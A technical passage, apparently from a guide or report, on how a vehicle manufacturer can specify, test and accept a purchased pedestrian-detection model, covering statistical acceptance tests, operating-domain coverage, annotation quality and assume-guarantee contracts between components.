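A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a supplier submits ten versions of a detector, each with a true recall of 0.91 and each tested on 32 new pedestrians, there is a 39% chance that at least one passes. To allow for this, the companies can agree on at most ten attempts and test each at 99.5% confidence, which takes 57 pedestrians instead of 32. They can use the same 57 every time, provided the supplier learns only that a version failed. If its developers see which pedestrians the detector missed, they can fix those cases, which makes the calculation invalid.

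It therefore matters who holds the acceptance data. Werling and colleagues recommend restricting the developers' access to validation data so that it cannot influence development even indirectly. The manufacturer is the obvious holder, but the supplier may not want to hand over its model for the test, and a manufacturer with a launch date also has an interest in a pass. An independent test house that receives the model from the supplier and the images from the manufacturer avoids both problems. The developers still need to learn from failures, so the holder can release the images after a failed test and replace them with new ones from the same population.

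### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

The 300 million hours in the table illustrate an old argument. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody can measure the reliability of software whose failure would cost lives, because the required failure rates are so low that the tests would take far too long. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. They pointed out that if a system has run for some time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing, so a million failure-free hours alone are no basis for promising 100 million more.

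Besides the test results, assessors may know how engineers designed the system and how earlier versions performed. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor expresses such knowledge as probabilities before the test and updates them with the results. But an assessor can rarely justify a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, the method that Salako and Zhao use, requires only a partial statement, such as 90% confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. The assessor then calculates with the least favourable probabilities that fit this statement.

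If the required limit is 10⁻⁸ per hour, the least favourable case puts 90% of the probability exactly at 10⁻⁹ and the other 10% just above 10⁻⁸. After *T* hours without a failure, the confidence that the system meets the limit is

*0.9 e^(−10⁻⁹T) ÷ [0.9 e^(−10⁻⁹T) + 0.1 e^(−10⁻⁸T)].*

This reaches 95% after about 83 million hours, which is far less than 300 million but still over 9,000 years of driving. A single failure would lengthen the required test to about 540 million hours, even if the assessor can rule out rates below 10⁻¹⁰.

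*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns against basing safety claims on a falling number of takeovers by human drivers. It also concludes that prior knowledge helps substantially if the vehicle's design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing. Such expectations are hard to justify for a purchased model. A manufacturer that cannot inspect the model has little basis for being 90% sure that it meets a requirement as demanding as 10⁻⁹, and the result of the calculation is no more reliable than that 90% figure.

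Another response is to accept less certainty at first. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company puts vehicles on the road in stages and uses the failure-free operation of each stage to justify the next. Littlewood and Strigini calculated an even chance of another million hours without failure, but the chance for the next 50,000 hours is about 95%, so a company can sometimes defend a short stage when it could not defend a long one. This approach limits the risk during each stage but does not prove the final failure rate in advance.

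### The framework behind BMW's traffic-jam system

Werling and colleagues use the term "approval trap" for the attempt to prove safety by driving a finished car for long enough. Their framework, SIFAD (Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving), breaks the problem into parts that engineers can measure. Its published numbers are only illustrative.

The framework requires the system to cause injuries less often than human drivers do, with an added safety factor. In the example, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, so the limit for severe or fatal injuries is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour before the safety factor. Engineers divide this limit among hazard scenarios. In one scenario, the car ahead swerves around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. This happens about once in 50 hours, and a car that did not react would kill someone in one case out of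 ten. If the limit for this scenario is 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the system may fail in at most one in two million such encounters (5 × 10⁻⁷).

No test track can stage two million encounters. The solution is to have a camera, a radar and a laser scanner (lidar) watch the road separately and to brake when at least two of them detect an obstacle. Engineers can then test each sensor on far fewer encounters. Werling and colleagues estimate the probability of failure from *f* failures in *n* trials as

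*(f + 1) ÷ (n + 2),*

which is the average over all possible failure probabilities if every value was equally likely before the test. For failures over *T* hours, the estimate is (*f* + 1) ÷ *T*. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times, so the estimates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is

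*p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.*

Testing the three sensors as one closed system would take about 100,000 failure-free encounters to reach the same estimate, or 100 times as many.

These estimates are averages, not 95% bounds. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the average is 0.1%, but the 95% bound is 0.3%. A contract has to state which one the supplier must meet. The examples are also worth recalculating, because a later one prints the three sensor estimates ten times too low (10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻³, for instance). The combined system would comfortably meet the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ with the printed values, but with the correct ones it fails 22 times as often as the limit allows. Each sensor would have to complete about 2,450 encounters without a miss to bring the combined estimate down to the limit.

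The reduction in testing also depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that in one encounter out of 10,000, something about the obstacle makes both sensors miss it. A test with 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing no such case, even though the real failure probability is ten times the estimate that assumes independence. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to redundant software, because testing whether the parts fail independently takes as long as testing the whole system.

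Werling and colleagues acknowledge that sensors share weaknesses. For instance, radar and lidar can both fail to separate a stationary object from the background. They reduce these shared weaknesses by using different types of sensor and training each on its own data, then try to model the remaining ones in six steps.

| Step | What the engineers do | In the blocked-lane example |
|---|---|---|
| Factor screening | Find the conditions that affect each sensor | Position and angle of the stopped vehicle, own speed |
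| Dependency analysis | Draw a network of which quantities influence which | Speed affects all three sensors |
| Modelling conditions and collisions | Fit probabilities to fleet data and accident statistics | 72% of the stopped vehicles are cars, 28% trucks |
| Modelling performance | Estimate complete misses and the spread of detection distances | Repeated runs on a test track |
| Stochastic simulation | Draw random cases and calculate the injuries | 100,000 cases |
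| Sensitivity analysis | Find out what contributes most to the risk | Own speed |

A test plan that changes one factor at a time can miss effects that appear only when factors are combined. In the screening step, the engineers first use such a plan for 100 track runs and find no effect of the stopped vehicle's angle. They then test all combinations of four factors in 96 runs and find that the angle matters a great deal at high speed. The first plan varied the angle only at low speed, where it has no effect. A supplier that tests rain, darkness and distance separately can miss a dangerous combination in the same way.

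In the simulation, the scenario causes 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, more than seven times the limit for all scenarios together. The engineers find that the risk comes mainly from the car's own speed and that the stopped vehicles usually come from a congested adjacent lane. They therefore limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it, which fixes the problem without a better sensor. The simulation's margin of error of about ±20% covers only the randomness of the 100,000 draws. The result can be wrong by far more if the network omits a shared cause of failure.

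With this approach, the manufacturer needs all its suppliers to use the same recorded encounters and report the result of each one, including the detection distance. If a camera supplier reports only that it missed one encounter in 1,000 and a radar supplier reports only that it missed two, the manufacturer cannot tell whether both sensors missed the same encounter. Werling and colleagues keep the raw sensor recordings so that they can run later software versions on them without repeating the track tests.

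### How far to trust a simulation

SIFAD's simulation draws detection distances from measured data, so it does not need realistic images. Other simulators generate camera images and feed them to the detector. They can produce millions of rare encounters, but the results are useful only if the detector fails on artificial images when it would fail on real ones.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving in June, and that manufacturers must show that their virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria. According to a session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring cars in service than on strict pass/fail criteria, so they do not give suppliers and manufacturers a ready-made acceptance test.

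The detailed simulation annex in the older Regulation No 171 recommends that the manufacturer define in advance how closely virtual and real results must agree, compare them on measures such as detection rate and the moment braking starts, and estimate the remaining uncertainty. If part of the simulation comes from another company, the manufacturer should explain how it gained confidence in that part. The approval authority can repeat virtual and physical tests if their results do not match.

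On 7 October, ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506, the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments for automated driving. According to Highways News' November announcement, *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the scheme assesses how well the environment performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. A manufacturer can use the result as supporting evidence for approval under the new UN rules.

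The scheme helps less with a purchased detector than its title suggests, because its scope excludes the driving system's performance and the validation of individual simulation models, such as sensor models. The manufacturer and the supplier therefore still have to test whether the detector responds to a simulated child at dusk as it would to a real one, which depends largely on the camera model.

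The companies can check whether simulated results match real ones by recording real encounters, recreating each one in the simulator and comparing the results case by case. Comparing only the overall recall is not enough, because the detector could miss 5% of pedestrians in both the real and the simulated encounters but miss different ones. If all 300 pairs agree, for example, the companies can say with 95% confidence that the simulated result differs from the real one in less than 1% of such encounters. Lowering that 1% requires recording more real encounters, because simulated encounters with no real counterpart add no pairs.

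## Specifying operating conditions, training data and labels

A recall of 97% is evidence of the model's performance only in the conditions covered by the test images. If none of those images contains rain, the manufacturer does not know how the model performs in rain. The model is also most likely to fail in conditions missing from its training images. The manufacturer knows where its customers will drive and the supplier knows which images it has, so they need a shared list of operating conditions to check whether the images cover the expected driving.

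### From operating conditions to an input space

The manufacturer might state that the braking function works on city streets, residential streets and country roads in Sweden and Germany, by day and night, in dry weather, rain and snow. OpenODD, a format for such descriptions from the car-industry standards association ASAM, groups the conditions into scenery (such as road types), environment (such as weather and light) and dynamic objects (such as pedestrians). *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) distinguishes restrictive descriptions, which exclude unlisted conditions, from permissive ones, which include them.

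A manufacturer's statement of operating conditions may not mention fog. If the statement is restrictive, fog is excluded, so the supplier needs no foggy images, but the car has to recognise fog and switch the function off. If it is permissive, fog is included, and the supplier has to collect foggy images. If the two companies have not agreed which mode applies, each may believe that the other is dealing with fog.

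Engineers then turn each condition into an attribute with a set of possible values. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines an operational domain as a set of tuples, each with one value per attribute, such as (night, rain, country road). In the approach of Mattioli and colleagues, the developer samples data across the values of these attributes, and the specification lists the mandatory elements.

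The model receives only images, so its input space depends on the camera's height, lens and exposure as well as on the road. A description of only roads and weather would therefore be incomplete. *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026) counts the vehicle and its sensors as part of a dataset's description, and warns that models trained on images from passenger cars may transfer poorly to trucks and trams, whose sensors can sit higher. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* also requires the data to include pedestrians 10 to 100 metres away, at speeds from standing still to running at 15 km/h, and images showing the effects of known system failures.

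To plan the recordings, Kroth and colleagues compare the defined ODD with the recorded ODD, meaning the conditions in the existing data, and send vehicles out to fill the gaps. Roads are the easiest to plan for, because a crew can find cobbled streets, narrow junctions and tram crossings on OpenStreetMap. The crew can plan for weather only roughly. It cannot plan for roadworks or pedestrians' behaviour, so it has to record these when it happens to encounter them. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice of routes as an optimisation problem, in which the company tries to cover as many missing conditions as possible in as few kilometres as possible. For example, a recording made on a wet evening in a street full of parked cars can count towards several quotas.

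### Night, rain and a partly hidden pedestrian

The braking function should handle cases such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van on a rainy night. The companies might describe these cases with six attributes.

| Attribute | Values | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Day, dusk, night | 3 |
| Weather | Dry, rain, snow | 9 |
| Hidden part of the body | None, little, about half, most | 36 |
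| Distance | Five bands of 10 metres | 180 |
| Pedestrian | Adult, child, wheelchair user, person pushing a bicycle | 720 |
| Road | City street, residential street, country road | 2,160 |

Showing that recall exceeds 0.91 in each combination would require testing 32 pedestrians per combination, or about 69,000 in all, without a single miss. That is feasible if pedestrians are spread evenly across the combinations, but in ordinary traffic they are not. *AMFD* (2024) presents a collection of driving images in which annotators graded how much of each pedestrian was hidden. Of 8,042 pedestrians, 4,007 were fully visible and only 848, about one in ten, were heavily hidden.

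Suppose that 15% of the pedestrians a car passes appear at night, 10% in rain, and 10% are mostly hidden. If these conditions are independent, all three apply to 0.15% of pedestrians, or 150 out of 100,000. The other three attributes divide those 150 among 60 combinations. If 5% of pedestrians are children, 5% are on country roads and 20% are between 40 and 50 metres away, the supplier would have to record about 1.3 million pedestrians to expect one example with all six conditions. The true number is probably higher, because the conditions are not independent and few children walk along country roads on rainy nights.

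*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) looks for a model's weaknesses on such rare combinations by describing each one in text, using an image generator to make pictures from the description, and testing the model on them. This finds possible weaknesses with little effort, but a failure on a generated picture still needs to be confirmed on real ones.

Another way to save effort is pairwise testing, in which every combination of values from two attributes appears at least once. For the six attributes, this takes at least 20 cases instead of 2,160. However, the set can contain a rainy night, a mostly hidden pedestrian at night and a mostly hidden pedestrian in rain without containing a mostly hidden pedestrian on a rainy night. Covering every combination of values from three attributes would close this gap but take at least 80 cases. *Outline of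 an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) found in a small experiment that test data became less like the training data as the combinations grew from two values to three and four. The share of such cases that a detector passes therefore does not estimate its recall in traffic. The companies need a random sample for the recall figure and a separate set for the combinations.

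*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more systematic method, developed for aircraft collision avoidance, for shortening the list.

1. Group related attributes, for example the type and intensity of rain.
2. Find out which attributes depend on each other, and whether the dependence follows from physics or only from statistics.
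3. Remove combinations that are provably impossible or irrelevant to safety, and keep the doubtful ones.
4. Divide continuous attributes such as distance into bins, with finer bins where the attribute is more critical.
5. List every remaining combination without a single example, create those examples and check again.

In their case study, this removed about 60% of the combinations, because the physics of two approaching aircraft makes many of them impossible. Street scenes have fewer such constraints, since hardly any combination of pedestrian, weather and road is impossible.

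### Why variety is hard to measure

In this method, a bin counts as covered when it contains one example. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) instead counts the items that match a pattern and compares the count with a threshold, which suits a purchase specification better. A pattern can leave attributes open, so the companies can require at least 500 examples of mostly hidden pedestrians at night in any weather. Neither method detects a lack of variety within a bin. Five hundred frames of one man behind one van would meet that requirement, and so would 500 people in dark coats if clothing is not an attribute. Bins can also be too broad, since a single value for "night" covers both a bright shopping street and an unlit country road.

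A dataset can also contain everything in the wrong proportions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore distinguishes completeness, which means that the data cover the combinations in the ODD, from representativeness, which means that they follow the expected distribution. It sets no numerical threshold for either. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, measure representativeness, one attribute at a time, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

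*D = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) ÷ Q(x)),*

where *P(x)* is the expected share of value *x* and *Q(x)* its share in the data. *D* is 0 if the shares match. They suggest treating a value below 0.05 as excellent and one of 0.5 or more as a failure. They rejected the more familiar chi-squared test because it is unsuitable for large datasets. With a million images, for example, it would reject data with 10.1% rain when the target is 10%.

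The divergence has the opposite weakness for rare conditions, because it can stay low even when they are missing from the data. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair and the dataset contains no wheelchair users. Stefani and colleagues assign empty bins a share of one in a million to keep the result finite. The divergence is then about 0.006, and the dataset would count as excellent. Checking one attribute at a time also cannot reveal that a dataset with the right shares of rain and night contains no rainy nights. Stefani and colleagues leave such combinations to the separate check for completeness, so a supplier that reports only the divergence has not shown that its dataset is complete.

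The expected shares must also be known. The paper recommends taking them from real-world data if possible, then from simulations, physical assumptions or expert judgement, in that order, and marking the attribute as undefined if none is available. Even real-world data are doubtful for hidden pedestrians, because the detectors and annotators used to count them are likely to miss some.

### What a data specification contains

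Sangeeta Dey and Seok-Won Lee published a seven-field template for data requirements in 2023. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) reproduces it. The entries below are made up for the rainy-night example.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Type | Representativeness |
| Identifier | REP-7 |
| Description | The training data shall contain mostly hidden pedestrians at night in rain, on each type of road and in each distance band. |
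| Evidence | A count of separate encounters for each of the 15 combinations, by date and place |
| Acceptance criteria | At least 40 encounters per combination, from at least 20 different nights |
| Horizontal trace | COL-2 (routes and camera), ANN-4 (how annotators judge the hidden part) |
| Vertical trace | The limit on missed pedestrians at night, which comes from the hazard "car fails to brake" |

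The evidence and acceptance criteria make a request for "sufficient variety" specific enough for a supplier to price. At the rate assumed above, a car would have to pass about 400,000 pedestrians to record the 600 encounters this example needs, so the supplier will probably send crews out on rainy nights or stage some encounters with actors. If the supplier later asks to drop the requirement, both companies can use the vertical trace to see which hazard the requirement concerns.

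The other three types of requirement cover collection, preparation and annotation. Collection requirements specify which cameras, countries and dates the images come from, and whether the supplier may use bought or synthetic images. Preparation requirements can cover how the supplier removes duplicates and separates training data from test data. Images from the same drive should not appear in both. Abbaspour and colleagues distinguish parameters of the environment, such as the distance driven in each country, from parameters of the annotation, such as the minimum number of different traffic lights.

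The right balance depends on what the data are for. A supplier may deliberately fill 10% of a dataset with wheelchair users so that the model learns to recognise them. If the detector finds 85% of wheelchair users and 97% of everybody else, its recall on a test set with the same mix is 95.8%. In a city where one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair, its recall would be 96.9%. The risk calculation should use the second figure, but that figure almost completely hides the detector's lower recall for wheelchair users. A specification should therefore require the result for each group as well as the total.

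### Eighteen kinds of annotation error

All these counts rely on labels, including labels for how much of a person is hidden. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) classifies labelling problems into 18 types under completeness, accuracy and consistency, based on 19 interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes.

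| | Type of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Attribute omission | Nobody recorded how much of the pedestrian was hidden |
| | Missing feedback loop | Annotators never hear about a mistake and repeat it |
| | Privacy and compliance omission | Faces are still recognisable |
| | Edge-case omission | The guidelines do not cover a rare situation |
| | Selection bias | Most images show sunny days |
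| | Synchronisation and calibration issues | Camera and lidar place the same person in different spots |
| Accuracy | Wrong class label | A van has the label "truck" |
| | Bounding-box error | The box is too small |
| | Granularity mismatch | An American list of classes has no trams |
| | Insufficient guidance | There is no rule for poor visibility |
| | Bias-driven error | Annotators approve an automatic tool's labels unchecked |
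| Consistency | Inter-annotator disagreement | Two people label the same object differently |
| | Ambiguous instructions | Nobody has defined a "relevant" pedestrian |
| | Lack of purpose knowledge | Annotators do not know what the labels are for |
| | Misaligned hand-offs | Requirements change on the way from the manufacturer |
| | Limited review and logging | Too few people check the labels |
| | Lack of frameworks and standards | Buyers cannot compare annotation companies |
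| | Cross-modality misalignment | A box taken from lidar data misses the person in the camera image |

Many of these are causes of bad labels rather than bad labels themselves. For example, an ambiguous instruction leads to disagreement between annotators, which has its own row. Saeeda and colleagues say they include causes because they look at the whole life of the data. Including causes makes the list useful for auditing a supplier, but a company that adds up its errors by type will count some of them twice.

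The team started with 64 candidate problems and dropped those with three or fewer mentions, so the taxonomy also reflects what people talk about. The most frequently mentioned types were missing feedback loops and selection bias under completeness, insufficient guidance under accuracy, and ambiguous instructions under consistency. Nobody measured how often each error occurs in real datasets or how much it harms a model. Four senior practitioners reviewed the resulting taxonomy. The safety expert from a manufacturer compared it to the catalogues of failure modes engineers already use for hardware, and suggested using it in supplier reviews. One reviewer asked for a rating of each error's severity and probability, which the taxonomy still lacks.

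### From a vague instruction to a wrong test result

One researcher in the study recalled guidelines that did not strictly define "relevant" pedestrians, so annotators interpreted the word differently. The following example uses invented numbers to show how such guidelines can let a bad detector pass.

An annotation company receives the instruction "mark all relevant pedestrians" for both the training and the test images. Its staff decide that a person mostly hidden behind a parked van is not relevant because they are not yet in the road. Nobody has told the staff that the car is supposed to brake for people who step out from between parked vehicles. During training, each unmarked person counts as background, so the model learns to give low scores to people who are mostly hidden.

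The test recordings contain 522 pedestrians, 52 of whom are mostly hidden, and the annotators mark only the other 470. The companies have agreed on the test from the previous section, which allows 31 misses among 470 pedestrians and is meant to show a recall above 91%. The detector misses 14 of the marked pedestrians, so it passes with a measured recall of 97%. But it also misses 36 of the 52 hidden pedestrians, whom the function was partly designed to detect. Its recall over all 522 is 90.4%, below the 91% limit.

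The detector did find 16 of the hidden people, but the test counts these detections as false alarms because the people have no label. If the supplier raises the detector's threshold to get rid of these "false alarms", the detector will miss those people too.

An expert who rechecks the disagreements between detector and labels will find the 16, but not the 36 that neither marked. A random check of the cases where the two agree can reveal those, but only if the expert has better instructions than the annotators had. An attacker can also introduce this kind of unnoticed error by tampering with the labels.

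### Why the instructions stay vague

In the companion study, *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda and colleagues used the same group of experts to find out why companies do not write better instructions. They identified five challenges: rare cases, ambiguity, changing requirements, inconsistency between teams, and a shortage of money, people, time and tools. Gaps in covering rare cases came up in 16 of the 19 interviews.

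One data scientist pointed out that annotation guidelines cannot be both concise and complete. A perception expert at an annotation company preferred to simplify them, since nobody should have to read 140 pages before drawing a box. But a shorter guideline leaves more rare cases to the annotator's judgement, and a wrong label is most likely to matter in those cases.

Low pay and tight budgets explain many of the remaining problems. According to the interviewees, annotation is badly paid, so it attracts few specialists, and staff turnover is high. One company had cut its manual checks from 10% of the labels to 5%. Another interviewee estimated that repairing errors caused by a tight budget had cost three times as much as proper labelling would have. These are individual recollections, but they suggest that a manufacturer that pushes down the price of annotation should expect to spend money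 later on repairing errors.

The experts recommended testing guidelines on a few annotators before the main work starts, reviewing labels in several stages and sending unclear cases to a specialist. They also wanted each batch of labels linked to the version of the guidelines used for it. One interviewee's team could not trace which version had caused which problem. Without that link, a company that changes the definition of "pedestrian" halfway through a project has to recheck all its labels. Several experts favoured using automatic labelling tools to support annotators, although the taxonomy lists too much trust in such tools as a source of error.

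### DARS: agreeing on labels before anyone draws a box

Peng and colleagues propose a two-part remedy. The first part is a negotiation card, which the companies fill in together for each batch of data. Their example concerns automatic braking in dense city traffic and involves a manufacturer, a Tier 1 supplier and an annotation company.

| Field of the card | From the filled-in example |
|---|---|
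| System and model objectives | Brake for road users; any missed detection within 50 metres is a safety failure |
| Operational context and representation plan | Dense city centres; at least 10% wheelchair users, 15% e-scooter users and 5% children; at least 5% of road users more than half hidden |
| Ethical and legal constraints | Faces and number plates blurred before annotators receive the images |
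| Tooling, taxonomy and hand-off | A person pushing a scooter is a pedestrian, a person riding one is a rider; weekly batches of 1,000 frames |
| Quality assurance and feedback | More than 99% of road users labelled; a weekly check of 10% of the frames; a weekly video call about unclear cases |
| Guideline governance | The supplier's data team lead approves every change; each batch records the version of the card |

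The second part is a template for individual instructions, in the form "When [stimulus], in [context], the annotator shall [action], with [constraint]". Each instruction also has a reason, a test for whether the annotator has followed it, a picture and a link back to the card. Peng and colleagues distinguish three types of scenario:

- **Standard scenarios** cover ordinary cases, such as the difference between a pedestrian and a rider.
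- **Edge-case scenarios** cover rare but valid ones. If a person appears in a shop window but the 3D data show nobody there, the annotator ignores the reflection, because labelling it could teach the car to brake for nothing.
- **Exception scenarios** cover images that annotators should not label as usual. They flag an image for review if it is too blurred to recognise anything, shows an unblurred face or comes from outside the ODD.

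The instruction could read: "When a pedestrian in a city is partly hidden, the annotator shall draw a box around the whole estimated body, including the place where the feet touch the ground." The box covers the whole body because the software that predicts the person's path needs all of it. This instruction would have prevented the error with the 52 people, since annotators would not have had to decide who was relevant. It still needs a lower limit on how much of the body must be visible, because annotators will disagree about a person when they can see only a hand.

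The weekly check of 10% in the filled-in card covers 100 frames. If these contain 300 road users and the checker finds no missing label, the company can say with 95% confidence that annotators labelled at least about 99% of road users, provided the frames are independent. But at the minimum quota, only 15 of the 300 are more than half hidden. If all 15 are labelled correctly, the company can say with the same confidence only that annotators labelled at least about 82% of such road users. A separate, larger check of hidden pedestrians would be sensible. The companies should also state whether the supplier trains and tests the model on blurred faces, because the car's camera will capture unblurred ones.

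Peng and colleagues evaluated DARS by judging which part of the proposal, the card or the template, addresses each of the 44 causes of the 18 error types. They found that DARS addresses at least one cause of every error type. The card covers 29 causes and the template 18, with some overlap, but neither addresses annotator fatigue. From this coverage, they conclude that many errors come from a lack of agreement between companies rather than from careless work.

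No annotation company has yet used DARS in a documented project, and nobody has compared error rates with and without it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their mapping may be biased, that the example is simpler than a real project and that the positive reactions from industry partners were informal. The FAMER project, a Swedish research collaboration, lists the taxonomy, the companion study and DARS among its publications, so the evaluation is not independent of the diagnosis. The mapping also contains a contradiction of the kind the template is meant to expose. It gives "apply blur" as the annotator's response to a visible face, while the example instruction is to flag the image.

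Before requiring the card and scenario instructions in a contract, a manufacturer can test them cheaply by giving the same few hundred images to two groups of annotators. One group uses the existing guidelines, and the other uses a completed card and scenario instructions. An expert then counts the missing and wrong labels from each group. The images should include many hidden pedestrians, because almost any guideline works for a person in full view.

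## Combining component guarantees into a safety claim for the vehicle

Even a detector with good labels and good test results relies on other software to follow each pedestrian from frame to frame and decide when to brake. That software may come from other suppliers, each of which has tested its own part under its own assumptions. The manufacturer has to show that the parts are safe together. It can prepare for this by writing the requirement on each part as an assume-guarantee contract, which states what the part guarantees as long as its surroundings behave as specified.

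### The contract in words and symbols

A detector's contract might guarantee that the detector finds each pedestrian within 50 metres in at least 90% of frames, on the assumption that it is day or dusk and the lens is clean. At night, the detector could miss every pedestrian without violating this contract. A safety element out of context also comes with assumptions and guarantees, usually written in prose.

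Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, define contracts with sets, which lets software check how they combine. A behaviour is a complete record of one run, such as one approach to a pedestrian, with the value of every signal at every moment. A contract is a pair

*C = (A, G),*

where *A* contains the behaviours that meet the assumption and *G* those that meet the guarantee. A component *M* is the set of behaviours it can show. It fulfils the contract if

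*M ∩ A ⊆ G,*

which means that whatever it does while the assumption holds also meets the guarantee. Since the component owes nothing outside *A*, the formulas below count every behaviour outside *A* as part of *G*.

### When one component can replace another

A new component can take the place of an old one if its contract refines the old contract:

*A(old) ⊆ A(new) and G(new) ⊆ G(old).*

A replacement component has to work wherever the old one did and guarantee at least as much. Suppose the old detector finds pedestrians in 90% of frames, by day and at dusk, and the supplier offers a new one that finds them in 95% of frames, but only by day. Because the new guarantee doesn't cover dusk, the manufacturer has to examine the whole braking function again. If the new detector also covers dusk, every claim about the car that followed from the old contract still follows from the new one, provided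 both percentages measure the same thing.

### A guarantee that does not cover the next assumption

Two contracts fit together if the first component's guarantee and the car's operating conditions together ensure what the second component assumes. The three contracts below appear to fit. The tracker, which follows each person from frame to frame, drops anyone the detector has missed nine times in a row. The limit of nine comes from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), where five more misses would make the car hit a stopped vehicle. The other figures in the contracts are made up.

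| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Day or dusk, clean lens | Finds each pedestrian within 50 metres in at least 90% of frames |
| Tracker | At most eight consecutive misses of the same person | Reports each pedestrian's position without interruption |
| Brake controller | Uninterrupted positions from 30 metres away | The car stops before it reaches the pedestrian |

The car is driving at 50 km/h towards a man standing in the road. It records 30 frames a second and needs about 26 metres to stop. The detector misses the man in ten consecutive frames out of the roughly 130 recorded during the approach, so it detects him in 92% of frames and meets its guarantee. The tracker drops him at the ninth miss, when he is 30 metres away, and needs ten new detections before it reports him again. By then he is only 25 metres away. The car hits him at about 13 km/h, although all three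 parts have met their contracts.

Engineers can find this gap before anyone builds the car by composing the contracts:

*C₁ ∥ C₂ = ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂),*

where ¬ stands for all behaviours outside a set. The pair provides both guarantees. It needs both assumptions, except where the two guarantees already ensure them. For the detector and the tracker, "at most eight consecutive misses" remains as an assumption of the pair. No road or weather condition can ensure that, so the pair does not fit into the car.

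The manufacturer could limit the detector's consecutive misses to eight. It could also let the tracker extrapolate a lost person's movement for 20 frames, but the car would then sometimes brake for someone who has already left the road. Braking from 35 metres would tolerate this particular gap but would cause more unnecessary braking.

### Deriving the requirement for a missing part

A manufacturer often has most of the parts already and wants to buy the last one. If *(A, G)* is the contract for the car and *(A′, G′)* the combined contract of the fixed parts, the requirement for the missing part is the quotient:

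*C ∕ C′ = (A ∩ G′, (G ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′)).*

The missing part may assume the car's operating conditions and everything the fixed parts guarantee. It must achieve the car's guarantee and satisfy the assumptions of the fixed parts. Incer and colleagues give the example of a vehicle for which a company already has the powertrain.

If the detector is the missing part in the braking example, the quotient includes the limit of eight consecutive misses. This limit comes from the tracker, so an engineer working only from the safety goal "stop before the pedestrian" could easily leave it out. The quotient is also the least demanding requirement that still makes the car safe, so it gives the supplier as much freedom as possible.

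The quotient, which is the requirement calculated for the missing part, may refer to signals that the supplier's component never receives. *Pacti* (2023) presents a tool that calculates a requirement using only the missing part's own inputs and outputs, and *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) also removes variables from outside the missing part. Neither step ensures that anyone can build the part, because if the fixed parts are poor enough, no detector can meet the requirement.

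### The warehouse robot with a missing controller

In *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) tested this method on a simulated warehouse robot in October. The robot must drive 12 metres to a dock and stay at least 0.40 metres from a worker who crosses its path. The missing part is the controller that sets the robot's speed and turning rate.

| Fixed part | Assumes about the controller | Guarantees |
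|---|---|---|
| Perception | Turns at no more than 0.8 rad/s while a person is in view | Reports are at most 0.40 seconds old and overstate the distance by at most 0.30 metres |
| Localisation | Turns at no more than 1.0 rad/s in the two seconds before a stop | The estimated position is within 5 cm once the robot is at rest |
| Drive | Never turns faster than 1.0 rad/s | The robot moves at most 2 cm further than its commanded speed implies |

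The derived requirement contains all three turning limits and a safety margin. The reported distance to the worker must be at least 0.74 metres, which is the required 0.40 plus the tolerances. It must also cover how far the robot and worker could have moved since the report. At full speed with the oldest permissible report, the minimum is about 1.6 metres. A second requirement, which Damera and colleagues call "mission-only", is derived as if the fixed parts were perfect, and its minimum reported distance is 0.40 metres.

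A language model then acted as the supplier. None of the controllers it wrote passed the tests, so it chose from 384 ready-made ones. Only 12 of these pass the tests for the derived requirement, and all 12 are safe even when the fixed parts only just meet their contracts. Of the same 384, 112 pass the tests for the mission-only requirement, but 88 of those are unsafe under the same conditions. The model's first choice with the mission-only requirement was safe, but three of 20 further choices were unsafe. Damera and colleagues ran one of the three in the full simulation.

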